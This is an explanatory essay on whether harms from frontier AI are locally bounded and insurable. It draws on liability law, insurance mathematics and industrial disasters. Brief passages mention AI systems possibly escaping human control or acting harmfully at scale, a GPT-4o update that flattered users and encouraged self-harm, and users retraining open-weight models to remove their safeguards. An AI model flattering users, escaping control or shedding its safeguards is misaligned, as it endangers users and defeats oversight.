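# Whether most harms from frontier AI are locally bounded and insurable

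## The dispute and the background it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. These systems include chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that place orders or move money for users. They already cause familiar kinds of harm, such as giving wrong advice, deleting data or helping a fraudster write a convincing letter. Some researchers and some model developers also warn of far larger harms. Lawyers, insurers and policy researchers disagree about which kind of harm should shape the rules for AI developers. They therefore also disagree about whether the methods that govern oil platforms, aircraft and cars would be enough.

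### The two positions

Sceptics hold that the realistic harms from advanced AI are separate events, such as a hospital installing a faulty scheduling system, a defective product injuring its buyer, or a criminal cloning a voice to rob a family. In each case someone can identify the victims and estimate the cost, and existing law already establishes whom to sue or prosecute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend much of this outlook in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect a country that regulates the adoption of AI badly to suffer the resulting accidents "primarily locally", as happens with nuclear power, and they regard catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intent as speculative. They do not claim that liability and insurance suffice. They note that liability is hard to apply when nobody can establish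 what caused a harm, and they put most weight on resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover.

Their opponents answer that the harms that should determine the rules are neither separate nor easy to price. Thousands of businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect all of them at once. People can use AI to attack many victims, or to do far more damage than they otherwise could. AI systems might also escape human control, with no clear way to regain it. Any of these could cost more than the responsible company and its insurers can pay, and the threat of a lawsuit would then be a much weaker deterrent. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that liability after the event is alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand the dangers.

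Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave investors a version of this warning when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks, including that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warns its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that, according to the filing, a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of insurers. Companies have to disclose risks before a share sale, and their lawyers have good reason to list remote ones, so the filing is evidence that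 Anthropic considers such a loss possible but doesn't indicate how likely the company thinks it is.

At stake is whether governments can regulate AI developers as they regulate ordinary hazardous industries. If the sceptics are right, a legislature can ask for a safety plan, make companies pay for the damage they do, perhaps make insurance compulsory, and leave the rest to the existing regulators of banking, medicine or transport. If their opponents are right, those measures will deal with small losses but not with a very large one, so someone needs the power to act before it happens. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks of their models. Kapoor and Narayanan object to stronger measures, such as limits on which models a company may release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require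 Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that such limits restrict people who have done no harm, and would gain a few months at most before others matched the restricted capability. They accept that AI poses risks of misuse, and count audits and transparency among the measures both camps support.

### How hazardous industry manages harm

An industrial operator starts with a safety plan, which sets out the site's hazards and the controls against them. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people. The regulator must accept the plan before the platform may operate. Inspectors visit to check that the controls exist and work. If an accident happens anyway, the victims can sue for damages. Insurance helps ensure that the operator can pay them, and the insurer sets its own conditions because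 it loses money if a careless client causes an accident.

These arrangements support one another. An article in Lawfare explains that courts in negligence cases often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence against the defendant, and also consider whether the defendant met its industry's safety standards. A company that ignores an inspector's findings therefore creates evidence that can be used against it in court. Negligence law already applies to frontier developers, who may owe damages if they negligently develop, store or release a system that causes physical harm or property damage.

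The insurer's role is less familiar. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes it in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers must hold reserves against the losses they may have to pay. When a line of business becomes too costly on the existing terms, they narrow the cover, raise the price or impose conditions, and companies accept the conditions because few can operate uninsured. American fire codes owe much to this process. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments routinely adopt model codes from that association and one other body as law. Legislatures sometimes create demand for insurance directly, as Massachusetts did when it made motor liability cover compulsory in 1927. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) points out that motor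 insurers also give discounts to safer drivers, so the price can reward care.

Insurance may have helped make anaesthesia safer. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recount how American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims data after premiums rose in the 1970s. They used the data to work out safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Equipment and training also improved over those decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers.

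Liability has two weaknesses that bear on AI. First, companies that fear a lawsuit may suppress the findings of their own investigations, and Trout and colleagues report evidence that this already happens after cyberattacks. Second, a company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, so the prospect of those damages does not fully deter it. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, ordinary damages can make developers bear the cost of insurable risks, but no court could enforce an award for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant or stops the legal system from functioning. It proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases, where the defendant can still pay.

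California has begun to borrow selectively from this toolkit. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. It requires large AI companies to report their technology's risks and their safeguards against them, much like an industrial safety plan. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, put more weight on holding companies liable for harm. The 2025 law drops that emphasis and limits financial penalties to $1 million.

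### From developer to the person harmed

Frontier AI usually reaches the public through several companies, whereas an oil platform has one operator. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many companies build their own products. Another company might turn that model into a research tool for lawyers and sell it to a law firm, which is then the deployer, the business that puts the system into use. If the tool produces a made-up court deadline and a client loses a case because of it, the client has probably never dealt with the developer.

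The client would normally sue the law firm. Air Canada was in a similar position as the deployer of a customer-service chatbot that invented a refund policy, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to honour the discount. A deployer can try to recover the money from its supplier, but suppliers' contracts often limit what they will pay. CSIS finds that these limits shift the remaining risk from AI vendors to the companies that use their products, and then to consumers. A rule that holds only deployers liable may therefore give the developer, who knows most about the model, little reason to spend money on preventing the fault.

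### Insurance in plain words

If 10,000 firms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing $1 million, an insurer that covers all of them expects about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and needs at least $1,000 from each firm. This payment, made in advance and usually every year, is called the premium. The actual premium would be higher because the insurer has running costs and must keep spare capital for bad years. The calculation works because one firm's loss doesn't make another's more likely, so a year with twenty claims would be rare and a year with a thousand practically impossible.

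A policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under one policy. If a firm has a $5 million limit and a court awards $8 million against it, the firm must pay the other $3 million itself. The limit commonly applies to the total of all claims in a policy year, so several moderate claims can also use it up.

Liability insurance pays what the customer owes to other people and usually the cost of defending against their claims. Other policies cover the customer's own losses, such as a database that an AI agent has deleted. A business that deploys AI may need both.

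Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. Another company takes over part of an insurer's losses in return for part of the premium, which lets the insurer write larger policies and survive a bad year. Reinsurance spreads a loss across more companies without reducing it, and when one event hits many insurers at once, the same reinsurers will receive claims from several of them.

### How large is a catastrophe?

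Insurers call a loss catastrophic when it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. Writers on AI policy usually mean something far larger, and statutes set their own thresholds. Two people can therefore disagree about whether private insurers can cover catastrophes and both be right. In a July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues use the term "societal-scale risk" for events that cost more than about $50 billion. Using "societal-scale catastrophe" for events of that size avoids the ambiguity.

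| Approximate size | What it corresponds to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $25–50 million | Highest limits per customer in specialist AI insurance in 2026 | CSIS |
| $300 million | Total cover that OpenAI reportedly has | CSIS |
| Hundreds of millions | Losses that insurers start to call catastrophic | Trout and colleagues |
| $13 billion | The layer of US nuclear accident cover that the industry funds collectively | Trout and colleagues |
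| Tens of billions | US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update crashed computers worldwide | Trout and colleagues |
| $50 billion | The line above which a catastrophe counts as societal-scale | Trout and colleagues |
| $150 billion | US losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001, in 2026 dollars | Trout and colleagues |
| $20 trillion | US losses from COVID-19, in 2026 dollars | Trout and colleagues |

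The pandemic cost about 400,000 times as much as the most generous of the specialist AI policies would pay.

The $50 billion line is a rule of thumb. Trout and colleagues judge that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that well above this level only governments could supply most of the money. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in claiming that private insurers can handle everything below the line, though the other contributors include staff of reinsurance brokers, universities and AI developers. Where an event falls relative to the line also depends on which losses are counted. Deaths and destroyed property account for about $56 billion of the September 11 total, just over the line, and lost economic activity makes up the rest.

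### Three questions that the dispute runs together

The statement that most AI harms are locally bounded and insurable contains two claims, and people who make it often add a third without saying so.

A harm is locally bounded if something in the situation where it occurs limits the number of victims, the duration and the cost. This is different from being insurable. Anthropic agreed to pay a fixed sum of $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, but Sellers reports that its insurance did not pay for all of it. Insurers do sell cover against hurricanes, even though a single hurricane can strike several countries.

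Whether a harm is insurable depends on the market as well as on the harm. A private insurer must be able to offer a premium that both sides accept and still stay solvent, and there are established tests for whether it can. Insurability can change as insurers collect data or as the law settles who is liable, and it can differ between harms from the same technology. Trout and colleagues think that cover for the everyday failures of AI agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. They do not expect this to happen by default. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) starts from the premise that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks and proposes passing them to investors through bonds.

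The remaining question is whether the most common harms matter most, which a count of incidents cannot settle. Ten thousand losses a year of $100,000 each total $1 billion. An event that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year also costs $1 billion a year on average, but in most years it would not appear in the claims record. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for this example, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that real estimates of AI catastrophe are not much better founded, because there is no set of similar past events to calculate them from.

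## What it means for a harm to be locally bounded

A locally bounded harm has limits on where it spreads, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts and what it costs. A small loss isn't necessarily bounded, because it may have stayed small only by luck, as when a lorry's brakes fail on an empty road. Calling a harm bounded requires naming what would have stopped it from growing.

### Four kinds of limit

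Distance often limits the area a harm affects. A toxic gas thins out as it drifts, so people ten kilometres away breathe less of it than people next door. A finite stock often limits the number of victims, since a tank holds only so many tonnes and a batch of medicine only so many doses. The harm may end when the source is shut down or the dangerous substance decays. The value of the property at risk limits the cost. A warehouse fire, for example, can't destroy more goods than the warehouse contains.

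Contracts limit money in a weaker sense, since they cap what one party owes another and leave the harm as large as before.

Some limits are physical and hold even when everyone on the site is careless. Others are controls, such as alarms, valves and inspections, which work only while someone maintains them.

Some harms may escape all of these limits. In *Living in and coping with world risk society*, the sociologist Beck (2011) describes risks such as climate change, nuclear waste and financial crises, which cross borders, take effect after long delays and have causes too tangled to assign reliably. He contrasts them with the accidents of an earlier industrial age, which societies tolerated because they could compensate the victims.

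### Bhopal and Chernobyl

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Broughton (2005) recounts in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* that three safety systems were out of action: the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas, the refrigeration unit meant to cool the tank, and the flare system. The gas killed an estimated 3,800 people immediately, and another 15,000 to 20,000 reportedly died early over the next two decades.

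With the controls at Bhopal gone, only physical limits contained the harm. About 40 tons of gas escaped over some 90 minutes, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, and exposure fell roughly in line with distance from the plant. The cloud spread only about 7 kilometres, but the accident was still one of the worst industrial accidents in history because more than half a million people were within reach of the gas.

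The boundary may have been wider than officials thought. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) compared people who were in the womb during the leak with other age groups, both near Bhopal and further away. It found signs of harm up to 100 kilometres from the plant, whereas health officials had treated a radius of 4.5 kilometres as exposed. Men born within 100 kilometres in 1985 were more likely to report cancer three decades later. But only 17 of the 7,031 men in the sample reported cancer, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

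The harm has also lasted. Some 337 tonnes of hazardous waste stayed at the abandoned factory until January 2025, and IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march* (2026) describes survivors still demanding compensation and medical care 42 years after the leak. Union Carbide's financial liability ended early, when it settled for $470 million, and families of the dead received $2,200 on average. Broughton notes that at the rates American courts were awarding asbestos victims, the company would have owed more than the $10 billion it was worth and insured for.

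The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed far fewer people at once than the Bhopal gas leak, but its contamination spread much further. Gale (2026), in *Chernobyl at 40 years*, counts 32 immediate deaths and notes that the reactor had no containment building. According to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), major releases continued for ten days and contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, roughly 1,300 times the area within 7 kilometres of the Bhopal plant. Some 350,000 people had to leave their homes.

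Wind and rain determined where the fallout from Chernobyl landed. Radioactive caesium turned up in fish from lakes as far away as Germany and Scandinavia. In Britain it settled in upland peat and accumulated in grazing sheep. According to the food regulator, the FSA, restrictions originally covered 9,800 holdings with more than 4 million sheep. The BBC's *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms* reports that the last controls in England and Wales ended only after 26 years.

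WHO estimates that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people could eventually die from the accident. Gale regards such predictions as unverifiable, because any increase in cancers would be undetectable among the billions that people develop anyway. The cost is also hard to establish, because markets did not set Soviet prices. Belarus alone put its losses over 30 years at $235 billion, a figure that GreenFacts reproduces. That would place the accident well above the $50 billion line for a societal-scale catastrophe.

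Chernobyl partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nuclear accidents mainly harm the country that regulated badly. The Soviet Union was responsible for the reactor, and most of the damage was in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, which were all Soviet republics at the time. But the fallout also affected sheep farmers in Wales for a quarter of a century, although they had no say in Soviet reactor safety.

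### Asbestos

Each injury from asbestos affected one person, and a court could put a price on it. American employers used the mineral widely until the early 1970s, and workers who inhaled its fibres could develop scarred lungs or mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, often decades later.

Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, found that about 730,000 people in the United States had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, at a cost to businesses and insurers of more than $70 billion. That is about $96,000 per claimant, of which roughly $40,000 reached the claimant after legal and other costs. The claims named at least 8,400 defendants. A liability insurer can easily pay one claim of that size, but at least 73 companies facing large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. The trusts from those bankruptcies pay injured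 people only a fraction of what their claims are worth.

Insurers were slow to recognize the full scale of their losses. KCIC, a consultancy, relays an estimate that by 1994 they had paid or reserved only 33 percent of what they would eventually owe for asbestos and environmental claims. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) cited projections that asbestos exposure in the United States would eventually cost $200 billion to $275 billion. Insurers' own share, after reinsurance, is about $100 billion, according to AM Best's *Best's Special Report*. In 2024, some fifty years after asbestos use peaked, the asbestos losses they recorded rose by 37 percent to $1.5 billion.

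Harm from ordinary industry is only sometimes local, though both camps in the AI dispute tend to treat it that way. One industrial harm crossed borders, and another, from asbestos, was repeated so many times that it bankrupted dozens of firms. Liability law did not fully compensate the victims in either case. Asbestos also undermines Beck's contrast between old and new risks, because it was an ordinary building material, yet its harm was long delayed and responsibility for it was disputed, both of which Beck associates with new risks. A comparison with industry therefore can't settle whether AI harms are bounded, so one has to look for the limits in each system.

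### What limits an AI harm

Distance does little to contain software. A fraudster can reach a victim on another continent as easily as one next door, and copies of a program cost almost nothing to make, so supply doesn't limit its spread. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also change it for every user at once, so both mistakes and corrections spread quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

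The setting in which an AI system is used still limits many of the harms it can cause. A hospital's scheduling system can misplace only that hospital's patients, and a legal research tool that produces a false deadline usually costs the client no more than the case was worth. Sceptics have a strong case about harms of this kind.

A business can add limits of its own when an AI agent acts on its behalf. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay invoices:

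- Permissions can restrict the agent to a list of known suppliers, so that it cannot pay a stranger.
- A spending limit can stop all payments once they reach, say, $2,000 in a day.
- Human approval can be a condition of any payment above $500, which catches large single errors if the manager actually reads the request.
- Withdrawal ends the harm altogether, whether the firm switches off its agent or the developer takes the model out of service.

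All four are controls, so like the scrubber at Bhopal, they help only while they work. They also suit some harms better than others. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from emailing patient records to the wrong person, and once other people have copied the records, nobody can undo the disclosure.

### One loss and the sum of losses

A harm can be bounded for each event but not in total, as with asbestos. The same can happen with the invoice agent. Let *n* be the number of copies in use, *p* the chance that a copy makes a wrong payment on a given day, *c* the largest payment it can make without approval, and *T* the number of days before someone stops the wrong payments. If each copy makes at most one such payment a day, the expected total loss is at most *n* × *p* × *c* × *T*.

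Suppose a million firms each run one copy of a model, one copy in a thousand makes a wrong payment on any given day, and each payment is capped at $500. That gives about 1,000 wrong payments a day, costing at most $500,000. If the developer withdraws the faulty model after ten days, the total is at most about $5 million. If the fault persists for three years, the total could approach $550 million, even though no single wrong payment exceeded $500. Losses on the worst day could also be far above the average, because a fault that struck every copy at once could cost $500 million within hours.

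The firm's approval rule sets *c*, but no single firm controls *n*. A firm that notices the fault can shorten *T* for its own copy, but only someone who can reach every copy can shorten it for all of them.

### Weights that anyone can download

Nobody can reach every copy of a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone with the file can run the model on their own computers. Several developers do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so some very capable models can be downloaded.

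A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A website can stop offering the file, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It can therefore no longer set *T* in the calculation above.

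After releasing a model's weights, the developer also cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Users can switch off any filter outside the model and retrain the model to remove the safeguards inside it. One person can then share the altered version with many others. Tse and colleagues come from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

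Some limits on harm remain even when a model's weights can be downloaded. A firm that runs a downloaded model can still restrict the model's permissions, cap its spending, require approval and switch off its own copy. The firm can also keep its data on its own premises, and a bad update from the developer won't affect it unless it installs that update. For well-meaning users, open weights can therefore make some harms more local. These limits disappear when the person running the model intends harm, because that person has no reason to impose them.

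Even then, Tse and colleagues note that serving and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Developers can also try to limit what a model knows before they publish it by removing dangerous material from its training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. They add that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data, so they also recommend releasing models in stages, which lets a developer watch how people use a model while the developer can still withdraw it.

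## What it means for a risk to be insurable

To offer an acceptable premium and stay solvent, an insurer has to predict the total cost of all its policies. The harms it covers need no natural limit, because the policy limit caps what the insurer pays, however much the victims lose.

### Why pooling works

Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million, and one firm's loss doesn't make another's more likely. An insurer that covers all of them expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of claims typically strays from that average, is

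√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9.95 claims,

or about $10 million. In roughly two years out of three, the total will fall between $90 million and $110 million. If the insurer charges each firm $10,000 for expected claims and holds a reserve of $30 million, or $3,000 per policy, claims will exceed the two together less than once in 500 years.

The pool has to be large. With *n* policyholders and a yearly chance of loss *p*, the standard deviation of total claims as a share of expected claims is √((1 − *p*) / (*n* × *p*)). At a 1 percent chance of loss, this ratio is about 100 percent for a pool of 100 firms, 10 percent for 10,000 firms and 1 percent for a million.

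Baruch Berliner, who worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, called it an apparent paradox that an insurer usually becomes more stable as it takes on more of other people's uncertainty. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) explains that the risks need not be identical or completely independent. A new risk helps if it reduces the insurer's standard deviation relative to its net premium income. But the insurer still needs enough independence between its risks. If one fault in a shared AI model could hit thousands of the 10,000 firms at once, a $30 million reserve would be far too small.

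### Heavy-tailed losses

Every loss in the example above is the same size. Some risks are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up a large share of total losses. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss. The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 3, a loss above $10 million is a thousand times less likely than one above $1 million. If α is 1, it is only ten times less likely, and each tenfold range of losses, such as $1 million to $10 million or $10 million to $100 million, adds the same amount to the average. Unless something caps the losses, the average is then infinite and no premium can cover it.

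Heavy tails make pooling less useful even when the losses are independent. Suppose *n* firms split all their losses equally. Each firm's share exceeds a very large sum *x* only if the total exceeds *n* × *x*, and with heavy tails this nearly always happens because of a single enormous loss. Any of the *n* firms could suffer that loss, each with probability (*m*/(*n* × *x*))^α. The chance of a very large bill is therefore about *n*^(1 − α) times the chance for a firm on its own. For ten firms, sharing cuts this chance to a hundredth if α is 3, but only to about a third if α is 1.5. Sharing makes no difference if α is 1, and it roughly triples the chance if α is 0.5.

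Real losses have a ceiling, if only because there is a finite amount to destroy. *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) studies insurers with limited liability, which can lose no more than their capital. It shows that they may refuse to cover heavy-tailed risks, or to share them through reinsurance, even when the market as a whole has enough capacity. Sharing these risks among a few insurers can leave each of them worse off, even though sharing among many would help them all.

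In a simplified example, each insurer in a group has $250 million of capital and covers one independent risk, with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. The insurers split all losses equally.

| Insurers in the group | Each insurer's share of one loss | Yearly chance that the insurer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | $500 million | 2% |
| 3 | $333 million | 3% |
| 10 | $100 million | 0.01% |

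If two or three insurers share their risks, a single loss bankrupts all of them, while bankrupting a group of ten takes three losses in the same year. Two insurers therefore have no reason to start sharing by themselves, and the group of ten may never form. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden suggest that a central agency could help by coordinating the insurers.

Insurers can also protect themselves from a heavy tail with policy limits. A $5 million limit caps the claim from a $1 billion loss at $5 million, which an insurer can pool like any other claim. The remaining $995 million falls on the policyholder or, if the policyholder can't pay, on the victims. The first few million dollars of an AI loss may therefore be insurable even if the rest is not.

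Nobody knows how heavy the tail of AI losses is. CSIS lists four cases: the CAD 812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to a system that confidently generates false content. That describes at least two of them poorly, since criminals made the Arup deepfake on purpose and Anthropic's case was about copyright. The amounts range over six orders of magnitude, but four prominent cases of such different kinds can't establish the tail exponent α for any one kind of loss.

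### Berliner's criteria

Berliner set out the conditions for insurability in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and insurers still use them as a checklist. Most writers count nine conditions, of which five are actuarial, two are market conditions and two are societal. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, lists all nine. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight because it doesn't treat legal permissibility as a separate condition.

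The first actuarial criterion is that losses occur at random. Losses from a chatbot that occasionally invents a refund policy meet this criterion. If a company keeps selling a medical chatbot after its own tests showed the advice was dangerous, the resulting losses are not random, because further injuries are close to certain. Jia and colleagues point out that it is difficult to assess whether a system's failures are random if nobody has systematically tested it.

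The insurer must also be able to pay for the maximum possible loss. A drafting tool at one small law firm can do only limited damage, but faulty code from a widely used AI coding assistant could disrupt services at many companies. Insurers traditionally paid most attention to the largest loss they considered probable. According to World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability*, the Geneva Association warned after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that insurers also had to evaluate the largest possible loss.

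Two more criteria concern the size and number of claims. The average loss should be moderate, as it is for mistaken refunds but perhaps not for copyright violations that lead to large fines. Losses should also be frequent enough for an insurer to estimate their rate. Customer-service errors are common, so claims data could accumulate quickly, but a year of claims about one model may be of little use for predicting losses from its successor. In *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms*, Selby (2024) describes a similar difficulty in cyber insurance, where attackers, unlike hurricanes, change their methods in response to defences.

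The last actuarial criterion is that the insurer knows nearly as much about the risk as its customer does. Otherwise, customers may take less care once they have cover (moral hazard), and those with the riskiest systems may be the keenest to buy it (adverse selection). The reinsurer Munich Re came close to meeting this criterion when it evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring the tool's performance. The criterion is harder to meet when a firm runs a downloaded model that strangers have modified, because the insurer may be unable to verify the safeguards.

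There is some evidence of adverse selection. In early 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. Demand for AI cover was higher among firms that had suffered severe AI failures. Those firms may have riskier systems, but they may also have learned that the risk is real.

The market criteria concern price and the amount of cover. Premiums must pay for claims and running costs while remaining affordable. This is easiest for a narrow task that the insurer can test. If a document-checking tool makes one error in every 10,000 documents, and each error costs $2,000, the expected cost is 20 cents per document. When the insurer can't measure the error rate, it has to add a margin for uncertainty, which may make the premium too expensive for small businesses. More than 70 percent of medium and large firms in the survey said they would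 pay at least 10 percent more for AI cover, but fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms did. The firms weren't committing to buy cover, and Jia and colleagues advise caution about how high the figures are.

Policy limits must be high enough to make the insurance worth buying. A small limit is enough for a shop whose chatbot can promise discounts of a few hundred dollars, but $300 million would cover only a small share of the losses of a developer facing claims in the billions. According to the full report (Geneva Association, 2026), frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase a firm's demand for insurance. Businesses seem to want protection mainly from large losses, which insurers are most reluctant to cover.

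The societal criteria are consistency with public policy and legal permissibility. Few people would object to insuring a hospital against accidental errors by its diagnostic software. Insuring a company that deliberately defames someone with a deepfake is more objectionable, and Jia and colleagues think insurers may exclude such uses. Even cover for accidents could conflict with public policy if it encouraged reckless use of AI, a concern Eling, Jia and Wang raise in an article for actuaries in *Insights*. The law on liability for negligent professional advice is well established, so an insurer knows roughly what it is promising to pay, but copyright law for AI-generated work is still developing, which makes that promise much harder to define.

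### How generative AI scores

Jia and colleagues rated generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content) against all nine criteria. Green meant minimal challenges, yellow meant some challenges, and red meant that the risk violates the conditions of traditional insurance. The most prominent problems were excessive maximum losses, large average losses and information asymmetry. All the red ratings were for actuarial criteria.

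CSIS reports this result in two conflicting ways. Its key judgments list loss frequency, the size of the largest possible loss, and information asymmetry as outright failures, and the other six criteria as at risk. Its detailed discussion replaces loss frequency with average loss, which matches Jia and colleagues' findings, and rates five of the other criteria yellow and one green. The key judgments are wrong about loss frequency. Jia and colleagues say that frequency is hard to estimate now, but they expect losses to be frequent enough in the medium term. The mistake matters because a shortage of claims should ease with time, whereas more data would not reduce the largest possible loss.

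The rating is an expert judgment that Jia and colleagues call "inherently subjective" and offer as a basis for discussion. They think generative AI risks could become easier to insure over time. The rating covers harm to businesses and leaves out wider social harms such as deepfakes in elections. It also doesn't apply to all AI, because they consider older systems that only classify or predict to be relatively insurable.

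A single score for generative AI also combines very different risks. Selby separates them into four classes according to the number, size and correlation of the claims:

- A chatbot gives one user a false or discriminatory answer.
- One company's chatbot repeatedly gives such answers to a popular question.
- Someone hacks one company's copy of a model and alters it, which leads to thousands or even millions of claims.
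- Someone attacks the developer and alters the model, or disables its safeguards, for every company that uses it.

Selby thinks that insurers are highly likely to be able to cover the first two, that cover for the hacked copy may be less affordable, and that only the attack on the developer may fail Berliner's criteria. He had no claims data to test this, and the classes are illustrations, but they help explain the Geneva Association's rating. Generative AI can fail on maximum possible loss because of the attack on the developer, even if mistaken answers from a single chatbot are easy to insure. The rating is therefore compatible with the sceptics' claim that most AI harms are insurable, if "most" refers to the number of incidents.

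Leung and colleagues reach a similar view after comparing 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They treat the independence of losses as a separate criterion, which the list of nine does not. They think the only new obstacle to insuring AI is that many businesses depend on a few foundation models. Other obstacles predate AI. For example, insurers have long refused to cover intentional wrongdoing, whether or not it involves AI.

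### Insurable, insured, compensable and measurable

A loss is insured if a policy covers it, whether or not it is insurable. An insurable loss can go uninsured because a firm declines cover that is easy to buy. An older policy can also cover an AI loss without naming it, so the insurer takes on a risk that nobody priced. This silent coverage makes it hard for firms to know whether they are covered. More than 60 percent of medium and large firms in the Geneva Association survey believed their existing policies covered generative AI risks, but their insurers may disagree.

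A harm is compensable if a court can order someone to pay for it. A voice-cloning scam is compensable because the victim can sue the criminal, but the criminal's liability is uninsurable because no liability insurer wants to cover a customer's deliberate fraud. A loss can also be insurable without being compensable. If a firm's own AI agent deletes its database, the firm may have nobody to sue, but it can still insure against the loss.

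A loss can be easy to state in money and still be uninsurable. A regulatory fine is an exact sum, but whether a company may insure against it depends on local law. Property damage is also fairly easy to value, yet reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain after the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993. As CSIS recounts, the government then had to organise a mutual reinsurance pool to keep central London insurable.

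An insurer can sometimes calculate a price for a risk and still be unable to sell the policy. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $1 trillion costs only $1 billion a year on average, but an insurer that promises to pay the full amount needs access to the whole $1 trillion. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them $50 billion a year and charge a premium of at least $51 billion. Insurers normally spread this cost by using the same capital to back many independent risks, but an event this large could consume all of it. Even if an insurer could raise the capital, hardly any customer would pay 51 times the average loss.

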